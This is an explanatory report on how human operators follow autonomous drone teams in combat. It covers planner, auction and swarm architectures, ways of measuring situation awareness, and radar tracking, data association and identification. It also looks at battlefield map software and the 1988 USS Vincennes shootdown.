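# How human operators understand what a team of autonomous machines is doing in a fast engagement

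## What is a machine team, and what does its operator need to know?

A machine team is a group of autonomous machines, such as drones, ground robots or air-defence launchers, that divide a task and coordinate among themselves, with or without a central controller. Armed forces want such teams because one person can direct several machines, and the machines exchange data and react faster than people can talk. The operator is the person who assigns the team its tasks and watches it. During an engagement, when weapons are in use or about to be, the operator may have only seconds or minutes to work out from a screen what the team is doing and decide whether to stop it.

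Ukrainian crews already fight this way on a small scale. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* described an attack in which three drones flew in darkness to a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strike among themselves. In a common mission of this kind, a Ukrainian officer told the newspaper, one drone scouts and two carry small bombs. The operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage. The scout maps the bombers' route to the trench, and software on the drones then chooses which bomber releases and when.

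So the operator knows the zone and the order, but not which bomber will drop, or exactly when. If a bomb lands on the wrong trench, the operator and the officers above still have to account for it, and saying that the drones worked it out explains little. How well they can explain it depends a lot on where in the team the decision happened.

### Where the decisions happen

The easiest arrangement to follow is a central planner, a single program that stores and assigns all the tasks. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes one that front-line units use to deliver cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, the software calculates routes for the whole group so that the aircraft do not collide, and every drone appears in one interface. The operator clicks from one drone to the next and flies by hand only in the final minutes. Because the plan exists in one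 place, a display can show each drone's planned route, and the operator can check whether the drone is following it. The operator cannot tell from the routes why the planner divided the work this way, or whether the plan still suits conditions on the ground.

A planner also needs a working link to its machines. Two industrial teams built large robot groups for OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that ran mock urban battles. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes one team, CCAST, in which a single person chose tactics in a virtual-reality interface and a central dispatcher sent them to the vehicles. The person could choose the vehicles or let the software choose them. CCAST's vehicles communicated through access points. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), the paper by the other team,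 from Northrop Grumman, points out that two neighbouring vehicles could communicate with each other only if both had a live link to the access point, and that this raised the risk of collision. When the link drops, the route on the screen is only the last one the planner sent.

Machines can also negotiate over who does which task. In a typical auction scheme, a task is announced over the radio, each machine answers with a bid that reflects, say, its distance and remaining battery, and the best bid wins. Northrop Grumman's software puts a task-bidding function on every vehicle. The Ukrainian trench missions look similar from outside. Their software, from a local company called Swarmer, determines which drone strikes first and adapts if one runs out of battery. The operator can see which drone has which target if the machines report it, but the assignment may change a second later. The bids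 stay on the machines unless a designer decides to transmit them. Transmitting more also uses network capacity. The officer told The Wall Street Journal that at one stage the drones swapped so much information that they overloaded their network.

In a swarm, in the strict sense, group behaviour arises mainly from each member following local rules, as in a flock of starlings, without a planner or an auction. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 such robots. Each robot sensed a signal that weakened with the square of the distance to a target, and steered by its own best reading and those of neighbours within radio range. An operator can see where such a group is dense, which way it drifts and how many members have stopped, but no display can show a plan, because the group has none. Its position ten seconds from now depends on many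 small adjustments the robots have yet to make.

Simple rules can also fail in ways that are hard for an observer to recognise. Russian V2U attack drones strike in a fixed order set by wing colour, and a drone that sees its predecessor miss takes over the target, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article from spring 2026. But a drone that only loses sight of its predecessor may attack out of turn and lead the drones behind it to follow. To a person watching from a distance, this error and a correct takeover could look the same for several seconds.

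Outward behaviour is generally a poor guide to how a machine team is organised. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), by the Ukrainian analyst Artem Veselov, distinguishes a large salvo on pre-programmed routes from a group that shares information and redistributes targets after losses. Between these are drones that follow a synchronised plan without communicating, which may look like a swarm from the ground. Real systems also mix types of organisation. In Northrop Grumman's system, a higher level sets the tactics and the vehicles bid for the tasks. Taranta and colleagues call it a swarming system but concede that "multi-robot system" is more accurate, because "swarm robotics" in the research literature typically means robots of one kind, modelled on biology, that communicate through pheromones or similarly simple channels.

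### Setting goals instead of steering

These operators all exercise supervisory control, which means they set goals for automated systems and step in when needed rather than flying the machines directly. In Northrop Grumman's system, for example, the operator orders a tactic, such as an "overhead scan" of an area. Tactic software divides the area into regions and sends drones to them with "move-to" commands. Each drone's own software then plans a path and avoids obstacles.

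These layers make it possible to command a large team, but they also hide the causes of a machine's actions. In an example from Taranta and colleagues, a separate behaviour on the machine may detect an inescapable danger, override the move-to command and engage the threat. The operator who asked for a scan would see a machine leave its route and attack, for a reason two layers below the command they gave.

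How much this matters depends on when a human has to agree. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. It is hard to tell which arrangement the Ukrainian trench missions use. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision; Alex Fink co-founded Swarmer. In The Economist's version, the operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers then engage it automatically. In the Journal's account, the operator gives "the command to engage when it is spotted", which could mean an order at the moment of spotting or an order in advance. The three accounts may describe different missions. An operator who approves each strike has to understand one target before saying yes, while an operator on the loop has to watch several things at once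 and notice if one is going wrong early enough to stop it.

The time available for that can be very short even with one aircraft. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an attack drone whose onboard software takes control for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, that stretch takes 18 seconds. In the cargo system, by contrast, software flies the long leg and a human takes control at the end, where most can go wrong.

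### Situation awareness, and how to measure it

The standard term for what the operator needs in those seconds is situation awareness. Mica Endsley, whose definition the field mostly uses, divided it into three levels: perception of what is there, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what comes next. Suppose one of the two bombers stops following its route. Noticing this is perception. Understanding that its battery is low and that the other bomber has taken over the drop is comprehension. Realising that the drop will now come later and that no aircraft remains for a second attempt is projection. An operator can watch every icon on the screen move and still have only perception. In a real engagement, even perception depends on software, which assembles the picture on the screen from sensor reports.

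Researchers measure awareness in two main ways. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the screen and asks factual questions: where are the active robots, how many will reach the target in the next few seconds? The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves afterwards, on ten items from 1 to 7. Three items cover demands on attention, D (how unstable, complex and variable the situation was). Four cover the supply of attention, S (arousal, concentration, division of attention, spare capacity). Three cover understanding, U (the quantity and quality of information, and familiarity). The score is

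SART = U − (D − S)

The D term explains much of why the two methods can disagree. An operator who has failed to notice a second group of aircraft will probably rate the situation as calm and simple. This lowers D and raises the SART score, even though freezing the screen and asking "how many groups?" would reveal the mistake. But SAGAT tests only what the experimenter thought to ask, its answers rest partly on memory, and it can't be used in a real battle because the action can't be frozen. SART records whether operators felt they were keeping up, which presumably affects whether they step in.

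Wattearachchi and colleagues used both methods with 31 people. Participants helped the 20 simulated robots find their target by marking hazardous cells on a tablet and swiping to push robots along. This was a laboratory search task with no weapons or live opponent. Each five-minute run stopped twice for 14 questions. Everyone completed three runs, one for each type of hazard, and then repeated all three.

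In the second round, people with better perception scores brought the robots closer to the target, with a correlation of −0.64 between score and remaining distance. The correlation was −0.60 for projection and a weak −0.32 for comprehension. These figures probably overstate the relationship a little, because the researchers focused on the second round partly for its larger number of significant correlations.

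Between rounds, however, neither the overall SAGAT score nor the overall SART score changed significantly, even though performance improved on one task and worsened on the other. The median distance to the target fell from 7.80 to 2.53 with randomly scattered hazards, but rose from 2.43 to 9.53 with a moving hazard. In an earlier study of fighter pilots cited in the paper, a new aircraft improved the pilots' awareness, but their mission results stayed poor because they had not yet adapted their tactics. Good awareness helps, but a high score does not guarantee that an operator will act well on it.

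### The people around the operator

Operating a machine team can take more than the one person at one screen described so far. In November 2021, Northrop Grumman's OFFSET team demonstrated one user controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, but an organisation with five roles supported that user. The team settled on these roles over five large field experiments by working out how much responsibility one person could carry without overload.

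The swarm commander sets the objectives, turns them into a mission plan and changes the plan as events unfold, but does not command the machines directly. That is the job of the swarm operator, who converts the plan into tactics, keeps watch on the situation, reports what the machines find and recommends what to do next. A swarm health engineer monitors the network and the condition of individual machines, and can diagnose faults remotely. The field operations officer handles launch, recovery, maintenance and safety, with field support personnel to do the physical work. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for support staff to shrink as the technology matures, and describe the field operations officer as partly a product of the experiments themselves. (Titles vary between teams. CCAST's "swarm commander" did command the vehicles.)

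So no single person has all the information. If a drone stops in mid-air, the commander knows what it was for, the operator knows which tactic it belonged to, and the health engineer may be the only one who can tell whether it is waiting or broken. An operator who needs to know that has to ask, which takes time. The Ukrainian missions divide the roles in the same way on a smaller scale, among a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. The officer said the job would take nine people without the software.

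### What is in use at the end of 2026

Independent reporting indicates that small coordinated groups are in regular combat use in Ukraine. The officer who spoke to the Journal said that his unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones, and that others had flown up to eight. Analysts told the newspaper that they knew of no earlier routine use in combat. A researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said that this fell short of what many would call a full swarm. Nearly a year later, in August 2026, Militarnyi still described the deployments as tactical and found that neither side had achieved autonomous coordination at scale. The same month, *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group links five bombers to one operator to save manpower. The cargo system dates from the same year,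 but the claim that it doubled one battalion's deliveries within a month comes from the ministry promoting it.

Company figures are much higher. Fink and Westlake write that Swarmer's software has "supported" more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but they do not say how many involved several drones coordinating rather than one drone using the navigation software. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Swarmer to acquire some intellectual property of drone maker Vataga Drone* (2026) reports that Swarmer's accounts show revenue of $310,000 for all of 2025 and $216,000 for the second quarter of 2026. Those revenues make it hard to picture 100,000 missions of the trench kind, though they do not refute the mission count, since a company may supply software cheaply in wartime.

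Flight tests with mixed aircraft have gone further in autonomy, though again most of the accounts come from the developers. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a flight that the American company announced in June 2026. Shield AI said its Hivemind software coordinated a V-BAT aircraft, which served as a radio relay, with several smaller Hornet drones, without direct human control of each aircraft. A third-hand account, InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), adds that the team loaded only a general plan beforehand and that the software reassigned targets in flight. It does not describe how much of those changes the people on the ground could follow. On 15 June Shield AI (2026) announced a further test in Spain, of collaborative strikes. By contrast, according to Janes (2026), the US Air Force itself confirmed that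 an MQ-28A Ghost Bat drone flew with a crewed F-15EX fighter during an exercise near Guam, but it did not specify what the two aircraft did together.

The US military wants one operator to be able to command a whole fleet of different vehicles. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened a $100 million prize challenge for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for many kinds of vehicle. Currently, according to Breaking Defense, all but the most basic tasks require at least one trained person constantly directing each drone. In the launch statement from DIU (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". By November the challenge had reached live testing. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous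 Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* lists two criteria for the evaluators: whether an entry lightens the operator's workload and whether it can integrate different vehicles. An entry could do well on both and still leave its operator with little idea why the fleet had changed course.

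## How is the picture of a battle built from sensor data?

On an operator's map, each drone, aircraft or vehicle appears as a small symbol with a position, a direction of travel, and a colour or shape that marks it as friendly, hostile or unknown. Each symbol represents a track, which is the system's running estimate of where one object is, how it is moving and what it is. Software builds tracks from the sensor's raw signal in a series of steps, each of which discards some information. There is usually a good reason to discard it, since nobody could read the raw data in time, but some of it would have shown the operator how uncertain the picture was.

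Most of the methods come from naval and air-defence radar. Published tests on groups of small drones are newer, and some are simulations.

### From an echo to a track

The first step is detection. A radar receives echoes from drones, but also unwanted echoes, called clutter, from waves, trees, rain and birds. Software deletes every echo weaker than a set threshold. Raising the threshold sends fewer false alarms to the later steps but also deletes more echoes from faint drones. Many radars also filter by speed, using the shift in frequency that a moving object causes (the Doppler effect) to remove echoes from anything nearly stationary.

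Both filters work poorly on small drones. These drones reflect little radar energy and often move slowly relative to the surrounding clutter, so a speed filter may fail to distinguish them from it, as *A Variational Message Passing Framework for Multi-Sensor Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) explains. The paper's method works from the raw radar signal instead.

The deleted data can be useful. Newman and Mitzel (2013), in *Upstream Data Fusion*, describe work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, their employer, that uses normally unused data from earlier in the processing chain. They report better detection for a given rate of false alarms, more accurate tracking and shorter reporting delays. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), the same laboratory's account, describes a US Navy system for sharing radar data between ships. When data from another ship show exactly where a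 target is, a radar can drop its usual thresholds at that spot and detect the target at much greater range, because the software no longer deletes the target's echo.

The second step is prediction. A radar sees each object only at intervals, so the software has to estimate where the object is in between. The usual tool is the Kalman filter. It predicts the object's present position from its last estimated position and speed, compares the prediction with the new sensor report, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the report. In one dimension:

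new estimate = prediction + K × (report − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction, and R is the variance of the sensor's error. K is close to 1 when the sensor is precise, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the report, and close to 0 when the sensor is noisy, so the estimate hardly moves. For example, if a drone is predicted to be 1,060 m from the radar with a standard deviation of 40 m, and the radar's error has a standard deviation of 30 m, K is 1,600 / 2,500, or 0.64. A report at 1,035 m then moves the estimate 64% of the way there, to 1,044 m, and reduces its standard deviation from 40 m to 24 m.

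After the update, a basic filter keeps only the new estimate and its uncertainty, not the report itself. It can also smooth away real behaviour. Many filters assume constant velocity between reports, so a drone that turns sharply appears to continue straight ahead on the screen until later reports correct the track.

When no report arrives, the software can let the track "coast" on prediction alone for a while. *Infra-Swarm* (2026), a method for robots in a dense swarm to follow one another's LED lights by camera, does this when a robot drops out of view. The software fills the gap with an interpolated path if the robot reappears, and deletes the track if the robot stays unmatched for several frames. On an operator's map, the same technique would produce a smooth trail that includes a stretch no sensor observed.

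### Which report belongs to which drone?

A sensor report does not identify the track it belongs to, so the system must match each report to a track, a step called data association. *State Estimation* (2026) notes that this is trivial with one object and no false alarms. It becomes hard when several objects fly close together.

Suppose that the software predicts one drone at 1,000 m and a second at 1,060 m. For both, the standard deviation of the difference between prediction and report is 50 m, which is what the 40 m and 30 m above give when combined: √(40² + 30²) = 50. A single report arrives at 1,035 m, 35 m from the first prediction and 25 m from the second. Assume that either drone was equally likely to produce it and that there are no false alarms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihoods are proportional to:

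first drone: exp(−35² / (2 × 50²)) = 0.783

second drone: exp(−25² / (2 × 50²)) = 0.882

The probability that the report belongs to the second drone is 0.882 / (0.783 + 0.882), or only about 53%. A simple tracker still assigns the whole report to the second drone, and the screen shows one definite label.

The calculation then drops the 47% too. The filter moves the second track to 1,044 m and cuts its standard deviation to 24 m, exactly as before. It makes the same cut whether the match is right or wrong, so even a wrong match makes a track look more certain. After a few such errors, each track may be following the other's drone while still looking precise.

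Swapping two drones' tracks may do no harm if both drones are hostile and identical. But a swap could be fatal if one is friendly or a missile is already on its way to one of them, because the identity and the engagement order are attached to the track.

With larger groups, a tracker can match all the reports to drones together instead of one at a time. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the set of pairings with the lowest total mismatch. It returns only that set, even though ten drones and ten reports can be paired in 3,628,800 ways and, in a tight group, many of those fit almost equally well.

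Other methods account for the uncertainty about which drone a report came from. In joint probabilistic data association, every plausible report updates a track in proportion to the probability that it belongs to that track. *State Estimation* gives the result as a weighted sum of the estimates that each report would produce if it were the right one, with each estimate weighted by the probability of its report. In the example (counting "no report" as one of the possibilities for each drone), the second track moves to about 1,052 m and the first to about 1,011 m. Their standard deviations fall only to about 33 m and 35 m, which reflects the uncertainty better than 24 m. However, the averaged tracks match neither possible case. If the report came from the second drone, the best estimates are 1,000 m and 1,044 m. If it came from the first, they are 1,022 m and 1,060 m. The averaged tracks have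 also moved towards each other, and in a long close encounter they can drift together until they coincide.

Multiple hypothesis tracking avoids the averaging. It stores both versions of events, one at 53% and one at 47%, until later reports make one clearly more likely. The number of versions grows quickly. Ten ambiguous reports in a row, with two possible matches each, produce 1,024 versions. The software has to delete the unlikely ones as it goes, so it also discards information, but later and with more evidence.

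This output is hard to show on a map. If the display shows only the leading version, the operator sees the same definite labels as before, and they may suddenly jump when another version becomes the leading one. If it shows both versions, two drones become four symbols. A shaded area for each drone would show its possible positions accurately, but the areas would overlap. In the example, the positions are also linked, so that if the first drone is at 1,022 m, the second is at 1,060 m, and no simple symbol can show that link. For an operator with a few seconds, a display that picks one answer may be the better design, provided it marks the answer as doubtful.

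Tests on small drones suggest that keeping track of the uncertainty about which reading belongs to which drone helps, at least inside the software. *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026) compared the Hungarian algorithm with joint probabilistic association on data from lidar, a laser rangefinder that returned only a few points per drone. Averaged over several detection settings, the probabilistic method cut identity switches from 4.4 to 1.6, with almost no loss in overall tracking accuracy. In the hardest case it still made 5 to 7 switches, compared with 10 to 12 for the Hungarian algorithm. Neither method made any when the drones stayed more than 5 m apart, which was roughly seven times the study's position error of around 0.7 m. The two drones in the worked example are only 1.2 standard deviations apart. The risk of a switch depends on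 the spacing relative to the sensor's error, and an attacker can choose to fly drones close together.

### Merging what several sensors see

Hills and the horizon block part of any single radar's view, so forces combine data from several. Before the software can merge data from two sensors, it has to convert them to the same coordinates and the same point in time. A radar whose bearing is off by half a degree places a drone 20 km away about 175 m to one side, which may be enough for the software to show one drone as two tracks.

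Armed forces mostly share finished tracks. Link 16 is a radio network over which ships, aircraft and ground units exchange standard messages in assigned time slots. *Single Integrated Air Picture* (Stevens) describes it as the main network on which all the US services build their shared air picture. A unit generally sends a track's number, position, motion and identity, but not the individual radar reports behind it. Each receiving unit has to work out whether an incoming track follows the same aircraft as one of its own, which is data association with less information. The standard itself also causes mismatches. *The Developer's Guide to Cursor on Target* (Butler, 2005), which promoted a far simpler format, reported that the Link 16 specification ran to 7,000 pages and that nobody had fully implemented it in 20 years.

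The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares the radar measurements themselves. Each ship receives the measurements from all the others, weights them by the accuracy of the sensor and runs the same calculations, so every ship should arrive at the same tracks with the same numbers. If one ship's radar loses a target, measurements from other ships keep updating the track. If a radio link fails, the network routes the data around the gap. A ship can guide a missile to a target that its own radar never detected. The US Navy's *CEC* (2021) lists ships, aircraft and Marine Corps units among the system's users.

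The 1995 installation needed 30 processors, an atomic clock and a cylindrical antenna 1.1 m across. Processors have shrunk since then, but small drones still have too little radio capacity, as the Ukrainian crews found when their drones overloaded the network.

*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* counts it as an advantage of CEC that firing on another ship's data looks almost the same to the crew as firing on their own, and that no ship needs an extra operator. The crew can open a display that shows a track's history, the sensors that contribute to it and the rules in force. This display explains unusually well where a symbol comes from, if the crew has time to consult it. Sharing data also spreads mistakes. The engineers had to add further checks because a rate of false tracks that one ship could tolerate was too high for a network. When two ships show the same track, their agreement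 is not independent confirmation, since both have calculated it from the same measurements.

### Friend, enemy or unknown

A radar track shows that something is there, but usually not whose it is. Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps by sending a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with the right code. A correct reply is strong evidence of a friend. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and airliners and many small drones do not carry a military one. Matching each reply to the right track is another association problem, and in a crowded sky the system can assign one aircraft's reply to its neighbour's track.

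When IFF replies are missing, systems rely on rules. CEC combines IFF replies with a target's speed and its position relative to borders and air routes, under rules that one designated unit can set for the whole network. A red symbol may therefore mean that an aircraft failed to reply, is flying fast and came from a particular direction, but the symbol does not show those reasons. Labels can express some doubt, since US military symbols include "assumed friend" and "suspect" as well as "friend" and "hostile". But crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft after a wrong identification.

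### Two sources for the friendly picture

The map can show an operator's own machines either because they report their positions, usually from satellite navigation, or because an external sensor observes them. Civil air traffic control uses both methods. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes systems that merge radar data and the positions aircraft broadcast into one track per aircraft.

A self-report identifies the machine that sent it, but the position it gives is only as accurate as that machine's navigation. Suppose jamming causes a drone's satellite receiver to give a false position. The drone reports itself at 1,000 m, with a stated standard deviation of 10 m, while a radar with a standard deviation of 30 m measures it at 1,300 m, its true position. Software that simply averages the two reports, weighted by their stated precision, puts the drone at 1,030 m with a standard deviation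 of 9.5 m. The merged position is 270 m wrong but looks more precise than either source. It also hides the 300 m gap between the reports, which was the best sign that something was wrong.

Better software checks whether two reports are compatible before merging them. Here it would keep them separate, so the map would show the friendly drone in the wrong place and an unknown object at its real position. This preserves both reports, but a nearby air-defence crew would see the drone as an unidentified aircraft.

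When a drone's radio link drops, it stops reporting its position, and the last reported position may stay on the map. The drone may be flying normally out of contact, or it may have been destroyed. Radar may still detect it, but the track will have no friendly label unless the software had already matched it to the drone. If the team coordinates by radio, a broken link can also change how the drones behave at the same time as the map stops showing their behavior.

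### Measuring the quality of the picture

Around 2000, the US armed services set out to build a "single integrated air picture", one consistent set of tracks for all their units, and needed a way to score it. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines the measures. The task force designed them for aircraft, including unmanned aircraft, and cruise missiles in conventional air defence, not for swarms. Fairbairn (2006) lists the same measures but uses "ID accuracy" for the identity measure that the task force calls "ID correctness".

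| Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Objects with at least one track, divided by all real objects |
| Clarity | Two figures: tracks per tracked object (ideally 1), and the share of tracks that follow nothing real (ideally 0) |
| Continuity | How often an object's track number changes while the system tracks it, and the longest stretch under one number as a share of its flight |
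| Kinematic accuracy | Root-mean-square error in position and in velocity |
| Identification accuracy | Tracked objects with the correct identity, divided by all tracked objects |
| Commonality | Tracks that every unit holds with the same number, position and identity, divided by tracks that at least one unit holds |

Two further measures record how many tracked objects have any identity at all, and how many have tracks with conflicting identities.

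A dense swarm can make all of these measures worse while the map still looks reasonable. For example, a radar might fail to separate some of 20 drones flying close together, so that only 14 have their own track. If three of those 14 also have a duplicate track and one more track follows a bird, the map shows 18 symbols. Completeness is 70% (14/20), there are 1.2 tracks per tracked drone (17/14), and one track in 18 is false. But the four extra symbols nearly make up for the six missing drones, so an operator who counts 18 symbols for 20 drones would think the picture nearly perfect.

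Duplicates of this kind are hard to remove. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) simulated tracking several drones by the 5G mobile-network signals they reflect, and found that the main difficulty was maintaining each drone's identity rather than detecting it. The software detected the drones far more often than it tracked them, and it often kept two identifiers on one drone at the same time. Joint association, which weighs all the possible matches together, did not reduce the duplicates. Identifiers per drone went from 1.30 to 1.40, a difference well within chance. The share of the scene that the tracks covered rose from 42% to 50%, but positions became less accurate. The lidar study had found a clear benefit from a similar change. The two tests differ in sensor, geometry and type of error (swapped labels in one, duplicates in the other), so their results do not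 really contradict each other, but they suggest that one algorithm may not solve both problems.

Swapped labels lower continuity, but the official score understates some swaps. It counts the fewest track numbers needed to cover an object's flight, so that the result does not depend on how the scorers match tracks to aircraft. Two labels that switch back and forth between two drones ten times therefore score the same as labels that swap once, although an operator trying to follow one of those drones would notice a considerable difference. If one drone is friendly and the other hostile, the swap also makes both identities wrong.

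Commonality falls as more units join, as the SIAP System Engineering Task Force expected, because the measure counts only the tracks on which all participants agree. If every drone in a swarm keeps its own picture, 20 drones count as 20 participants. The tolerances are also loose for a swarm. By default, two units could disagree about a track's altitude by up to 20,000 feet and still count as agreeing, and a whole swarm fits easily within that range.

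One remedy is to show the swarm as a single symbol with a number beside it, which air defenders call a formation track. The task force was planning to allow for formation tracks in the scores. Completeness and clarity are easy to adapt, because a track marked "20" can count as 20 drones, but the task force had not yet worked out how to handle continuity and accuracy. Operators face a similar difficulty, because the number doesn't show which drone has just left the group.

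The task force had no separate measure for the age of data because it reasoned that a picture that is complete, clear and accurate must also be timely. That is true when scorers can compare the picture with the real positions, as they can in a trial with instruments on the aircraft. In a battle nobody knows the real positions, so a symbol based on old data looks accurate until something contradicts it. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 56 m in two seconds, which is nearly the whole distance between the two drones in the worked example.

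The scores also describe the data a unit could display, not what its operator has noticed or understood. A perfect air picture makes situation awareness possible but does not guarantee it.

### The maps that crews use now

The Team Awareness Kit (TAK) is a US government map application for phones, tablets and computers. The *ATAK Software User Manual* (2026), for the Android version, describes a moving map that combines imagery with shared overlays and passes information between people in the field and their headquarters. Friendly positions come mainly from the devices themselves. If satellite positioning is off, users can place their own marker by hand, as accurately as their map-reading allows. *Improving Situation Awareness with the Android Team Awareness Kit (ATAK)* (Usbeck, Gillen and colleagues, 2015) notes that opposing forces do not usually wear tracking devices, so enemy symbols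 have to come from other sources, such as a video feed or a person tapping on the map. Users who broadcast a marker to everyone get no confirmation of who received it, so two people's maps can differ without either of them knowing.

TAK can exchange data in the Cursor on Target format that Butler described. Each message gives a location as an upright cylinder, wide and tall enough to contain the object with a confidence of one standard deviation. Its dimensions add the object's size to the position error, so a large object at a precisely known position and a small object at an uncertain one can produce the same cylinder. If the error is unknown, the system sends 9999999 metres. The application determines whether the operator sees a circle of the right size or just an icon.

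The basic message has no confidence value for identity. In a typical type code, the letter "h" marks an object as hostile without showing how sure anyone is. Butler left the value out on purpose. He gave the example of the red oak outside his office. He was 98% sure that it was a tree, 90% sure that it was an oak and 70% sure that it was a red oak, so it was unclear which single number should go in the message. The argument is fair for a detailed classification but weaker for friend or enemy, where one number would be useful because 53% and 99% call for very different behaviour. Butler proposed putting confidence in an optional extension and wrote that nobody had needed it so far.

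Age is handled better, because every message has a time at which it goes "stale", and if several messages describe the same object, the one with the newest timestamp counts as the most current. That rule depends on synchronised clocks and takes no account of accuracy, so a new but inaccurate position replaces an accurate one from a second earlier. It also works only if the messages use the same identifier for the object. Identifiers are normally based on the numbering of the system that sent them, so one aircraft reported through two systems can appear as two symbols unless other software matches them.

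TAK applications show the age of data differently depending on the job. In the Android version that Usbeck and colleagues described, the contact list shows green, yellow or orange according to the time since each user's device last sent a signal. In WFTAK, the version for US wildfire crews, an icon turns grey after five minutes without an update, and users choose when it disappears, if ever. Five minutes is reasonable for a fire engine, but a drone at 100 km/h would travel more than 8 km in that time. Skydio, an American drone maker, uses much shorter limits in its own TAK connection. The marker for an object that the drone is following goes stale after 2 seconds, and the marker for the drone itself after 60 seconds, in which a drone at that speed covers 1.7 km. A shared map can therefore show a position as live for anywhere from two seconds to five minutes after its last update, depending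 on who configured the source, and two equally bright icons may differ in age by nearly five minutes.

Ukraine's Delta combines far more kinds of data. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka began it in 2016, the Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023, and Ukraine's defence sector officially adopted it in August 2024, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* Its map accepts manual entries and data from sensors, trackers, radars and satellite providers, according to a NATO description reported in Ukrinform's *NATO praises Ukraine's Delta battlefield management system*. In 2025, then defence minister Denys Shmyhal ordered its use at all levels of the forces. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* says that commanders use it on laptops, tablets and phones, that it helps target more than 2,000 enemy assets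 a day, and that an AI component now detects enemy equipment automatically in real time. Janes found it unclear when the forces would fully integrate Delta or whether it would become their main system, since many units also use another map application, Kropyva.

Such a mix of sources makes it important to know how old and how certain the information behind each symbol on Delta's map is. A symbol might come from a radar reading a second ago, a satellite image from this morning, an AI detection in a drone's video or a soldier's tap on a phone. In its announcement, the ministry calls the system a source of real-time awareness but does not say how the map marks an old position or an uncertain detection, or whether an officer can tell an AI's identification from a person's.

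## What has happened when crews misread the picture?

The cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, US Army Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 and the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024 all shot down the wrong aircraft with automated air defences. There is enough evidence from each case to compare what the sensors recorded, what the screen showed, what the crew believed and what they did. None of these systems was a team of machines, but their crews faced much the same problem as someone operating such a team.

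### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a US Navy system that tracks aircraft, helps to classify them and matches them with weapons. On the morning of 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an official Navy history that draws on Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation, the ship opened fire on the boats at 9.43 and Iran Air Flight 655 took off at 9.47. The flight, an Airbus bound for Dubai, was leaving 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

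The ship's sensors worked, detecting the airliner shortly after take-off and receiving its correct civilian IFF code. They also received a military code, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground at the same airport, and an operator attached that code to the airliner's track. The officer coordinating air defence accepted the match because Iranian military aircraft could send both codes. A sailor checked the airline timetable but found no matching flight, because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the flight was late. Captain William Rogers then heard that an F-14 was heading for his ship. At that moment the forward gun jammed, and the hard turn to aim the other gun sent loose objects flying across the room.

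The track number then caused confusion. The crew knew the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following it as track 4131. By Cox's account, the Aegis computer matched the two tracks, kept 4131 for the airliner and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, which was descending towards its carrier. Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. The airliner was approaching at about 360 knots and still climbing, and the crew's own radar showed this under 4131.

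The crew now believed that an F-14 was diving to attack them. Ten radio warnings on distress frequencies went unanswered, and nobody tried the frequencies air traffic control used. When the aircraft came within ten miles, Rogers began the sequence of orders to fire. Two missiles hit it and killed all 290 people on board. According to *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, the decision to fire came four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar screen.

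Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, a less advanced ship, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He had pointed a missile radar at it, since a warplane with a radar warning receiver would probably react, and saw no reaction. He also saw a steady climb and detected none of an F-14's radar emissions. But he kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had a better picture than he did.

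### Why did the crew report a descent?

The ship's data recordings show the aircraft climbing, but many of the crew remembered it descending. Fogarty attributed the mismatch largely to stress. Investigators also used the term "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit ambiguous information to that expectation. Rogers argued instead that the crew had confused two aircraft because of the track numbers.

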